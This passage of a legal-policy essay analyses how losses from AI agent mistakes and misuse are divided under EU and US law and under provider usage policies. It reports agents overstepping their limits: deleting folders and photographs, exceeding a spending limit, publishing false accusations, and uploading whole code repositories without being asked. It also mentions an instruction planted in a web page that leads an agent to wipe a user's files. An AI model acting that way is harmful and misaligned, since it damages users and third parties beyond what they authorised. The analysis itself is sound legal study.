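*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that the person who grants an agent permission is often not the person who needs a remedy. Its study found that effects on third parties were often visible, but that third parties were rarely notified or given a way to challenge what the agent had done. People who never learn that an agent was involved are unlikely to benefit from a right to compensation.

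A user's permission cannot remove an outsider's protection. Yao accepts that users can recover less if they made an informed and specific choice to let an agent work alone. But permission to "send replies autonomously" does not excuse a design that lets the agent publish false accusations about someone else.

### An allocation by class of event

These arguments lead to the following division of losses between the user and the provider. "User" here includes a deployer that gives the agent its tasks. Outsiders keep their own claims in every row.

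| Event | Who should bear the loss | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does what the user asked, but the goal was a bad idea | User | The provider shares the loss if the agent recommended the goal with false certainty |
| Failure in intended use | Provider | Minus whatever a cheap precaution would have saved, if the user knew it was needed |
| Component fault | Provider | It can recover from the component's maker |
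| Foreseeable misuse that a practicable design measure would have prevented | Both | The user's share grows with what the user knew |
| Foreseeable misuse that no practicable measure would have prevented, after a clear warning | User | The warning must be specific to the danger |
| Abuse by the user | User | The provider also owes the victims if it neglected a cheap safeguard |
| Abuse by an outsider during intended use | The outsider; if nobody can find or collect from the outsider, the provider | Minus what a known, cheap precaution would have saved |

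*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a similar division, with the agent provider responsible for actions outside the authorised scope and the account holder responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. The table is more favourable to users who override a warning, because the provider still pays a share if it could practicably have removed the danger through better design.

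One undecided case is a vague request, such as "clean up old branches", that the agent interprets in a way the user did not intend. The provider should bear the loss if the step was irreversible and the agent could easily have asked. If the step was reversible but difficult to undo, who should bear the loss is less clear, because an agent that asks about every ambiguity becomes tiresome to use.

It is also unclear how much to expect of different users. A software company should know that it needs a separate backup, but a pensioner who asks an agent to organise family photographs may not. A provider that sells both the same agent can hardly apply one standard of care to them.

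The hardest case, which the cheapest-avoider test does not resolve, is a loss that nobody can avoid cheaply, such as when a general assistant sends a confidential letter to the wrong person. The provider can spread such losses across all its customers through the price, which favours making it pay, but only the user knew how sensitive the letter was. Insurance could compensate the user, but it would leave open which of them should pay the premium.

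## What liability law says about misuse and delegated tasks

Courts first ask what kind of loss occurred and who suffered it, not who could have prevented it most cheaply. The same mistake by the same agent can therefore give one claimant a strong case and another no case. The two areas of law that matter most are product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and contract law, which holds people to their agreements, including those they make through software.

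### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Under both, a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Article 4 of the new Directive includes software among products. According to the Directive's explanatory recitals, this applies whether the software runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. The provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that sells someone else's agent under its own name. If a company builds an agent on another company's defective model, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Whichever company pays can then bring a claim against the other under national law.

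The new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left a one-day gap because the old directive covers only products sold before that date. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

An agent already on the market stays under the 1985 rules, which do not mention software, until its provider substantially modifies it. A modification is generally substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard. Replacing the model behind an agent could easily meet this test, but a provider that planned for better models from the start can argue that it foresaw the change.

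A directive binds governments, and each member state has to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, gives the position less than four months before the deadline of 9 December:

| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation | Twelve, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along |
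| First steps only | Seven, including France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of these states have probably finished since then. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, but its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

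### Foreseeable misuse in the test of defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. The court applies the expectations of the public at large, regardless of what the claimant believed.

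"Reasonably foreseeable use" is much wider than intended use. According to the recitals, it includes use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". This combines ISO's definition of foreseeable misuse with the lawfulness test that CEN and CENELEC added. The European Union's example is a machine operator who loses concentration, which ISO also lists. A user who approves an agent's fiftieth request without reading it is in much the same position.

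The Directive also treats warnings much as ISO does. A manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe with a warning, or escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

One recital deals almost directly with failures in intended use. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for any resulting harm. A provider would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that nobody told the agent to delete the folder. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, so the claimant still has to prove a defect. The provider can reply that every language model makes some mistakes and that the public knows this. That reply is weaker if the provider advertised the agent as fit to work alone, because the advertising raised the level of safety people could expect.

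The test for defectiveness concerns safety, which the recitals distinguish from fitness for use. An agent that books a dull hotel has done its job badly, but that does not make it defective under this test.

Proving a defect in an agent could be very expensive, so Article 10 requires courts to presume one in certain situations:

- the provider fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court requires it;
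- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the product obviously malfunctions during reasonably foreseeable use;
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. The second will help few claimants for now, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. How the third applies to agents is uncertain. The recitals' example is a glass bottle that explodes, which no customer wants, but users sometimes ask an agent to delete a folder. The fourth seems the most useful, since the claimant would not have to explain how the model works.

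Providers also have a defence if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. This partly addresses the fear that providers will be judged with hindsight, but it offers little protection against claims about agents that exceed their task, because researchers have already measured that behaviour. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

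### The claimant's fault and the provider's terms

Misuse can affect a claim at two stages. The court first asks whether the manufacturer should have allowed for the misuse when designing the product. If so, the product may be defective despite the misuse. Under Article 13(2), the court can then reduce or refuse compensation if the claimant's fault contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the harm. A user who knowingly gives an agent the only copy of a file could face a similar reduction. The Directive sets no scale for these reductions, so courts in different countries may reduce similar claims by different amounts.

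Under Article 13(1), by contrast, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party's act and a defect together cause the damage. The recitals apply this to an attacker who exploits a security weakness. If an agent follows an instruction planted in a web page and wipes a user's private files, the user can therefore claim the whole loss from the provider without first finding the attacker. The user still has to show that the agent was less secure than the public could expect. A successful attack may not be enough to show this, because no agent resists every such attack.

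Article 15 prevents a manufacturer from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. A clause that makes the user responsible for everything the agent does has no effect on a claim under the Directive. The provider can still use its terms to show what it told the user, which may affect how a court assesses the user's fault.

### Which losses count

These protections apply to a short list of losses in Article 6. The examples below apply the list to agents.

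| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| An agent that controls a heating system causes burns | Yes, as personal injury, which also includes medically recognised psychological harm |
| The same agent damages a home | Yes, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for work |
| An agent deletes private photographs | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a client list | No, because the data serve a professional purpose |
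| An agent pays the wrong person | No, because the only loss is money |
| An agent leaks a confidential letter or unfairly rejects a job applicant | No, unless a covered kind of damage also results |

A company cannot claim under the Directive for lost business data, because only natural persons can claim and Article 6 covers only data "not used for professional purposes". The Article 6 limit also rules out claims by self-employed people for their business data. PocketOS could not have recovered anything under these rules for its deleted database.

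According to the recitals, data used partly for work are also excluded, to avoid too many lawsuits. Property used for both work and private purposes is covered. If a freelance translator uses one laptop for work and family life, the laptop is covered, but an address book on it that lists both clients and relatives is not.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in a French trade publication, likewise concludes that sellers of agents will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The Directive still covers much the same losses as a law written for physical products, plus the loss of private data. It omits most of the losses that office and shopping agents are most likely to cause, so the strict rules on defects and contract terms will often not apply.

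### Misuse in American product liability

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. A claimant usually argues that the design was defective or that the manufacturer failed to warn of a danger. A third type of claim, for a manufacturing defect, applies when an item departs from its design. This type fits software poorly because every copy is normally the same.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out the two tests Florida courts use for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product is not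 reasonably safe without it.

Both tests limit misuse as a defence. A manufacturer does not have to design for a use it could not foresee, so unforeseeable misuse can defeat the claim entirely. If the misuse was foreseeable, the design can still be defective, and the manufacturer's main remaining argument is that the user was partly at fault. The jury then divides the fault between them by percentage.

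### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to supervise. McGee pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's limit of 45 miles an hour and took the car to 62. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

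The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records a good deal of evidence about misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering function to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver", but the software let drivers turn Autopilot on along two-lane county roads like the one in this case.

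McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He frequently responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. In machinery terms, this was a simple way to defeat a safeguard. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

Tesla's advertising gave a different impression from its manual. In one commercial, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Nothing shows that McGee saw it, although he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website. He expected Autopilot to stop for a parked car, but he admitted knowing that he was responsible for driving safely and that the car would not stop for signs.

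In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the claims against Tesla for design defect and failure to warn go to trial but dismissed those for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. Stempel (2025) reports in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* that Bloom did not find the driver, McGee, automatically solely responsible because of his careless driving, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The warning claim survived partly because drivers might have had trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

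On 1 August 2025 the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025) puts McGee's share of the fault at 67% and Tesla's at 33%. The total includes $200 million in punitive damages. The other $43 million is Tesla's third of the victims' losses, which implies that the jury valued those losses at about $130 million.

After the trial, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the injuries and that the company had no duty to warn. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where its supporters filed a brief in July, so the verdict may not stand.

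In that brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups argue that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers can misuse it. The victims' lawyers had identified three missing features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that none of these was standard in 2019, the relevant year for judging the design under Florida law. They add that the automatic braking could make cars stop for objects that pose no danger.

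Their argument on causation has some support from the victims' own experts, who testified that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. But their argument about extreme recklessness is hard to reconcile with the 23 strikeouts, since Tesla had plenty of notice of how this customer drove. The provider of a hosted agent often has similar records. A provider whose logs show a user repeatedly approving dangerous actions within a second will have trouble calling the next such approval unforeseeable.

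The victims were bystanders, which greatly affected the result. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the drivers themselves, and that with the same division of fault a driver would recover nothing in most states, because those states bar claims by anyone who bears most of the blame. A user who switches off an agent's confirmations against clear advice is like McGee, and the people the agent then harms are like the two pedestrians. The same misuse could therefore bar the user's claim while still requiring the provider to pay the others who were harmed.

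The effect of advertising is less clear. The misrepresentation claim failed, and nobody can tell how much the commercials influenced the jury. Before the trial, Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* suggested that juries may be more willing to blame the designer when a company markets its product as the start of an "autonomous" future. The verdict fits that suggestion, but a single case is weak evidence.

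### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI's defence relies on Adam's breach of its written rules. Raine concerns a chatbot, but a provider of agents could use the same defence.

OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and, Futurism reports, attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company based this on its terms, which require users to follow usage policies that prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

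The five labels have different legal effects. A court can find a design defective even if the use was unauthorised and unintended, as long as it was foreseeable. The prohibition makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable, because companies rarely forbid uses they haven't considered. The prohibition may still help OpenAI argue that the user shared the fault, although a jury may expect less care from a teenager in distress than from an adult at work.

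The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". If the evidence supports this, the death would be closer to a failure in intended use than to misuse. After the family sued, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress. Further safeguards were therefore technically possible, but it is unclear whether they would have prevented this death.

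In December 2025 the case was before the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI had raised the misuse defence in a filing but had not yet established it. The filing is therefore evidence of how a provider uses its policies in litigation, but it is not a precedent showing that the argument works.

### Two further obstacles for claims about agents

American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in its output. Other courts may treat an online agent as a service, in which case the claimant would usually have to prove negligence.

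Most states also apply the economic loss rule, which generally stops a buyer from using product liability to recover purely financial losses. The buyer has to rely on the contract instead. If an agent pays €20,000 of a firm's money to the wrong supplier, the firm has suffered such a loss. Deleted data are harder to classify, because courts could treat the deletion as property damage or as a financial loss.

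### Contracts made by an electronic agent

Electronic contract law treats some delegated tasks much more simply. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made through "electronic agents", programs that act "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew what they did or read the terms. A federal statute from 2000 also recognises these contracts if the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract would bind.

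The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent has authority from a principal, who can sometimes escape a deal by showing that the agent exceeded that authority. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, took the view in its 2006 restatement of agency law that a program is only an instrument of the person who uses it. On this view, a user who tells an AI agent to spend no more than €500 has configured a tool, so a seller who receives an order for €900 can normally hold the user to it.

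Holding users to what their agents buy suits ordinary purchases. The seller cannot see the user's instructions, while the user chose the agent and could have set a limit on the card. If every buyer could cancel by blaming the software, sellers would probably refuse orders from agents.

The law makes only narrow exceptions for obvious mistakes. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in Singapore's Court of Appeal, automated systems traded cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court upheld the trades because the winning side's programmer had not known of any mistake or tried to exploit one. Looking at what the programmer knew made sense because the software always gave the same output for the same input. It makes less sense for a language model, whose developer cannot predict each offer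 it will make.

A model law that the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 has a better test for agents. The other party to a contract cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A hotel that receives an order for 400 rooms from a private customer should probably check that the order is intended. A conference organiser who receives an order for an ordinary sponsorship package has less reason to check, so this test might not have helped Sebastian Heyneman in Davos. The model law is also not binding until a country enacts it.

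Contract law is little help when the agent harms someone without making an agreement, for example by deleting files or publishing an accusation. It also leaves open whether the provider must reimburse the user. A user can owe the hotel €900 and still have a good claim against the company whose agent ignored the limit, because the two contracts are separate and the hotel's right to payment does not show that the agent worked properly.

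When an agent makes payments, a bank is also involved. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses. American rules protect bank customers against unauthorised transfers, but generally not when the customer gave the means of access to the person who made the transfer. It is unclear whether software counts as a "person" under these rules.

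### Regulators and legislators in 2026

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A provider can therefore still argue that the user misused the agent.

Andrew Ferguson's September remarks against treating AI tools as people support the same conclusion. They suggest how the Federal Trade Commission, which he chairs, may respond to companies that blame a "rogue" agent, but a speech does not give an injured customer a right to compensation.

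The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would go further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. This would help people like the pedestrians in Benavides. It might not help the user who set the agent to work, because the user may not count as a third party. The text may change considerably.

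By contrast, a Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. Electrek reports that it died in committee on 13 March, and that the arguments for it overlapped with those the state attorney general's office later made to the Eleventh Circuit in the Tesla case. The bill's sponsor can reintroduce it.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove causation in claims based on a company's fault, including claims for losses outside the Product Liability Directive where national law allows them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October over whether to bring such rules back. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for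 harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. Her argument is reasonable against more safety requirements, but the AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it cannot replace liability rules.

### One business loss and one consumer loss

Two hypothetical cases show how these rules apply together. In both, the provider advertised the agent for the task, first sold it after 9 December 2026, and did not tell the user to check each step.

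A five-person architecture company asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent deletes the folder for a current project, and redrawing the plans costs €40,000. This is a failure in intended use, so on the arguments of principle the provider should bear most of the loss. The company has no claim under the Directive, because it is not a natural person and it used the data for professional purposes. In the United States, the economic loss rule would probably also limit the company to a claim under its contract. Under the contract, the company has to show that the provider broke a promise, and its damages may be capped. A court would enforce such a cap more readily against a business than against a consumer.

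A retired teacher in Lithuania, which has transposed the Directive, asks the agent to sort her family photographs and book a hotel for under €500. The agent deletes the photographs and books a non-refundable room for €900. A specialist recovers the photographs for €600.

The photographs are private data, so she can claim the €600 if the agent was defective. If she had ignored a clear reminder to make a backup, the court might put a quarter of the blame on her and award €450. The provider's terms could not reduce that further. If nobody could recover the photographs, she might receive less, because the Directive leaves compensation for sentimental value to national law.

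The extra €400 for the hotel is a purely financial loss, which the Directive does not cover. She probably owes the hotel the full price, since nothing about the booking looked wrong. The EU's 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not normally apply to accommodation for fixed dates. She would have to claim the €400 under her contract with the provider, using consumer law on unfair terms and faulty digital services.

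| Loss | EU Product Liability Directive | American product liability | Contract with the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's plans, €40,000 | No claim | Probably no claim | Possible, subject to any valid cap |
| The teacher's photographs, €600 | Good claim if the agent was defective | Uncertain: are data property, and is the agent a product? | Possible |
| The hotel overspend, €400 | No claim | Probably no claim | Possible, with consumer protection |

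The main uncertainty in the teacher's claim is whether one bad deletion makes the agent defective. She could argue that the public is entitled to expect an agent sold for sorting photographs not to destroy them, and that deleting them was an obvious malfunction. The provider could answer that it tested the agent thoroughly and such errors are extremely rare. That answer would fail for a glass bottle that explodes, because defectiveness under the Directive depends on how safe the product was, not on how careful its maker was. A court may hesitate to apply the same standard to software that nobody can make perfect, particularly if the agent moved the photographs to a recycle bin and she emptied it.

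## Usage policies compared with the framework

The architecture company that lost its plans and the teacher whose agent overspent on a hotel would both depend largely on their contracts with the provider. Providers usually have a usage policy, which sets out what people may and may not do with their models, and separate terms of service, which allocate legal responsibility. The European Commission treats both as helping to define an agent's intended purpose, so their wording can also affect which rules apply to the product.

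### The texts and their dates

Several providers rewrote these documents in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. SpaceXSI (formerly xAI), which develops the Grok models, last updated its *Terms of Service - Consumer* (2026) on 27 October. People who use Grok inside the social network X fall under X's own terms instead, which took effect on 9 October. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service* had recorded no change to them by 17 November.

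Anthropic's contracts are older. The latest versions found are the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective 8 October 2025, and the *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic commercial terms* dates to 17 June 2025. The customer's plan determines which contract applies. The consumer terms cover someone who runs Claude Code on an individual plan, and the commercial terms cover a firm that runs it on an Enterprise plan.

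Loyal Agents, a project that advocates that providers accept duties of loyalty and care towards users, compared the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. At that time, OpenAI's American consumer terms dated from 1 January 2026, and the general Google terms that govern Gemini dated from 22 May 2024. Either may have changed since. The table omits Microsoft because the comparison did not include it. "Unclear" means the answer cannot be determined from the April summary.

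| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the agent for? | Not stated | Not stated | Unclear | Not stated, though SpaceXSI lists kinds of action |
| What are the limits of its competence? | Not in the policy; some system cards | A general warning that actions may go wrong; some system cards | A general warning of inaccuracy | A general warning that actions may go wrong |
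| Does the provider address good-faith misuse? | Only by requiring human review of high-stakes actions | Partly, through review rules and safety advice | Unclear | No; the user must arrange safeguards |
| What happens in cases of abuse? | Detailed prohibitions, monitoring and loss of access | The same, with wider access for vetted professionals | A separate list of prohibited uses | Prohibitions; SpaceXSI can disable actions and close accounts |
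| Who answers for the agent's actions? | Mainly the user | The user | Mainly the user | The user |
| Do the advertisements agree? | Depends on how payment features ask for approval | Not fully: Anthropic promotes unattended work but tells consumers to confirm actions | Unclear | Unclear |

### Prohibitions without a purpose

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all list what users must not do, but none of them states what its agent is for. OpenAI used to come closer, since its policy changelog says the document was called "Use case guidelines" until November 2021 and listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve as well as uses it disallowed. Developers also had to register their applications until November 2022, when OpenAI switched to automated and manual monitoring for violations.

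A provider can therefore describe acceptable uses in advance, at least when its customers are developers who each build one product. This is much harder for a chat box that anyone can type into. Still, the change matters under the CEN and CENELEC scheme, where the intended use of a product without a stated purpose is whatever people would generally expect. An agent with only a list of prohibitions has a very broad intended use. If it books the wrong hotel or deletes the wrong folder, the user has broken no rule, and the event is a failure in intended use.

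The warnings about competence are too general to show which tasks an agent is suited to. Anthropic tells consumers that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended", which is true of every action the agent could take. A user cannot learn from any of these documents whether it is sensible to ask an agent to merge two customer databases.

OpenAI and Anthropic devote far more space to abuse. Both prohibit fraud, weapons development and attacks on other people's systems, and both monitor for violations. Anthropic may warn users, or slow or end their access. Security and life-science professionals can apply for fewer restrictions through its verification programmes. Anthropic also states that a blocked request does not by itself mean that the user broke the policy, which helps protect honest users. OpenAI offers appeals, and can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners.

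Good-faith misuse gets less attention. OpenAI writes that it assumes "the very best of our users", but its policy has no advice for someone who approves actions without reading them or grants an agent too much access. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy*, which applies the general rules to agents, begins with surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, on the company's agent for office work, is more practical and advises users to stop the task and report it if Claude tries to open unexpected resources or asks for sensitive information unprompted. This advice helps users who are watching the agent, but people often delegate a task so that they can do something else.

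Some good-faith misuse violates usage policies. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards", and Anthropic bans intentionally bypassing the restrictions in its products. An employee who uses a script to click "approve" so she can meet a deadline probably breaks both rules. She would then be in the same category as a fraudster under these policies, although the provider may treat her more gently.

OpenAI also prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". This is reasonable because an attacker can easily claim to be a tester, but outsiders find some of the failures that providers miss. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) found that 18 of 30 agents had a bug bounty or another programme for reporting vulnerabilities. Such programmes let a provider invite testing on stated conditions, but those that cover only security flaws would miss cases where an agent harms its user even though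 every component is working.

### Conditions on high-risk uses

The ten-person firm asked an agent to shortlist five of 200 job applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow this, with conditions.

OpenAI prohibits the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, housing, credit, insurance and medicine. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the current wording as a clarification of earlier requirements.

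Anthropic's policy is more detailed than OpenAI's clause. It lists eleven areas in which a model's recommendation is high-risk, and its entry on employment includes screening and ranking candidates. Before anyone acts on a recommendation, a person with suitable training or experience must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. The firm must also tell applicants that it used AI. OpenAI's clause doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified or the firm to disclose its use of AI.

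Neither policy specifies how much the reviewer must check. If the firm's owner reads only the five chosen applications and agrees they are good, she has reviewed none of the 195 rejections, which are the decisions most likely to harm someone. Since Anthropic's list expressly includes rejecting candidates, its policy seems to require her to review the rejections too, or at least a sample of them, but a busy owner could easily read it differently.

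OpenAI's clause fits agents better in one respect, because it covers transactions, submissions and "other steps" as well as decisions, whereas Anthropic's requirements for non-physical uses concern recommendations. Anthropic also exempts an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made. Suppose a landlord decides to end the tenancy of flat 12 and tells an agent to send the notice, but the agent sends it to flat 12 in a different building. Anthropic's policy would apparently require no further review because a person made the decision, while OpenAI's would require a human to review the notice before it went out. In many failures in intended use, the goal is sound but the agent gets a step wrong.

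These conditions are unlikely to keep an agent out of the AI Act's high-risk class, because a provider that permits recruitment with human review has not excluded that use. A company that builds a general office agent on one of these models would need to exclude recruitment itself and keep its advertising consistent with that exclusion, which may be difficult. Staufer and colleagues found that 11 of 30 agents were advertised as automating work across business functions such as human resources, sales, customer support and IT. A buyer could reasonably take "human resources" to include hiring, although it can also mean tasks such as approving holiday requests.

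A provider's documents can also conflict. Anthropic's usage policy treats a personalised recommendation to buy a particular share as a high-risk use, which it permits if a qualified person reviews it. Anthropic's consumer terms, however, forbid relying on the service to buy or sell securities, or to give or receive advice about them. Reading the terms as an extra restriction on individual customers would reconcile the two. But the usage policy also applies to those customers, and someone who read only that policy would conclude that investment advice was allowed. This falls short of the Commission's demand for limits that are clear and coherent across all materials.

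OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for a ChatGPT Wallet and for financial plugins. Offering a wallet doesn't contradict the ban on unreviewed high-stakes actions, since buying a train ticket is hardly high-stakes. A plugin that could move a customer's savings without the customer's approval would be harder to reconcile with the ban. Whether the product and the policy agree depends on when the software stops for approval and whether the customer is then expected to be the reviewer.

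### A machinery rule inside a usage policy

Anthropic's requirements for physical equipment come closest to ISO 12100. They apply to hardware, such as a robot arm or motorised gate, that acts on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone. Anthropic says that before connecting a model to such hardware, users should assess what could go wrong, whom it could affect and how much control they would keep. This short risk assessment includes the possibility that an outsider manipulates the model.

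A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If that person intervenes, or if the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the equipment must stop or hold a safe state. Limits on speed, force, temperature and similar quantities must be "independent of model output", so the equipment itself or a separate controller has to enforce them. If the model then commands a dangerous speed, the motor will not reach it. ISO ranks built-in measures above warnings for the same reason.

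No similar rule applies to an agent that handles only money and files. An equivalent rule would require a bank or a separate program, not the model, to enforce any spending limit, and would require deletions to remain reversible for a set time. An agent with a bank login can do financial damage from which its user never recovers. Anthropic could argue that a wrong payment is still less serious than a crushed hand, and ISO's definition of harm supports that view, but these protections often cost less than a safety controller.

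Usage policies make the customer responsible for assessing risk even when the model controls hardware, whereas under ISO 12100 the manufacturer of a press assesses its risks. A model provider has a fair reason to do it differently, since it cannot know whether a customer will connect the model to a greenhouse fan or an industrial oven. But this means the party that knows least about the model has to allow for its failures.

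### Who answers for the agent's actions

The terms are much more definite about who is responsible than about purpose or competence. Anthropic's consumer terms define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as operating software, and make the user responsible for all of them. *Using Cowork safely* restates this responsibility for published content, purchases and changes to data.

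SpaceXSI's terms go further. They define "Agentic Actions" to include running code, sending messages, changing files and dealing with third parties such as banks. The user bears "any consequences, costs, or liabilities" of these actions. SpaceXSI doesn't promise that an action will be accurate, safe or even legal, and disclaims all liability for it as far as the law allows. A later sentence has the user accept liability for actions "you direct". A user who asked for a hotel and got a conference sponsorship could therefore argue that nobody directed the sponsorship. But the broader clause isn't limited to actions the user directed, so this argument might fail.

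X made a smaller change. Its January 2026 terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, already made users responsible for their use of the service and for content, including prompts and outputs. X explained in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) that the October version would "better reflect" this responsibility by extending it to "features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf". X presents this as a clarification, but it does close a gap. An agent that follows an account or buys something has arguably produced no content, so a user could have claimed that the old wording did not cover the act.

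None of these clauses distinguishes between the classes of use. The user is responsible whether the agent commits fraud on request, makes a mistake after the user skipped a check, or does something harmful during an ordinary task. The arguments for making the provider pay are strongest in the last case. *Loyal Agents* found the same general pattern in all four consumer products it compared, and paying for a subscription did not materially change it.

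A case from July 2026 shows how awkward such a clause can be. A researcher found that Grok Build, the company's coding assistant, was sending entire code repositories to storage that the company controlled. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that this appeared to be far more than the tool needed, and that some customers may have had to replace passwords and keys in their code. The company said it would delete the data. The incident predates the October terms, but their definition of an agentic action includes "data processing", so a literal reader could hold the customer responsible for a comparable upload. That would be odd, since the customer did not ask for the upload and may not have known about it.

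### A breach nobody requested

Anthropic's usage policy and commercial terms together create a risk that a customer could miss by reading only one of them. The usage policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply with it, including when those agents act through browsers and connected systems. The commercial terms require the customer to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over use that violates the policy, and to pay any resulting judgment. The ordinary limit on liability does not apply to this duty.

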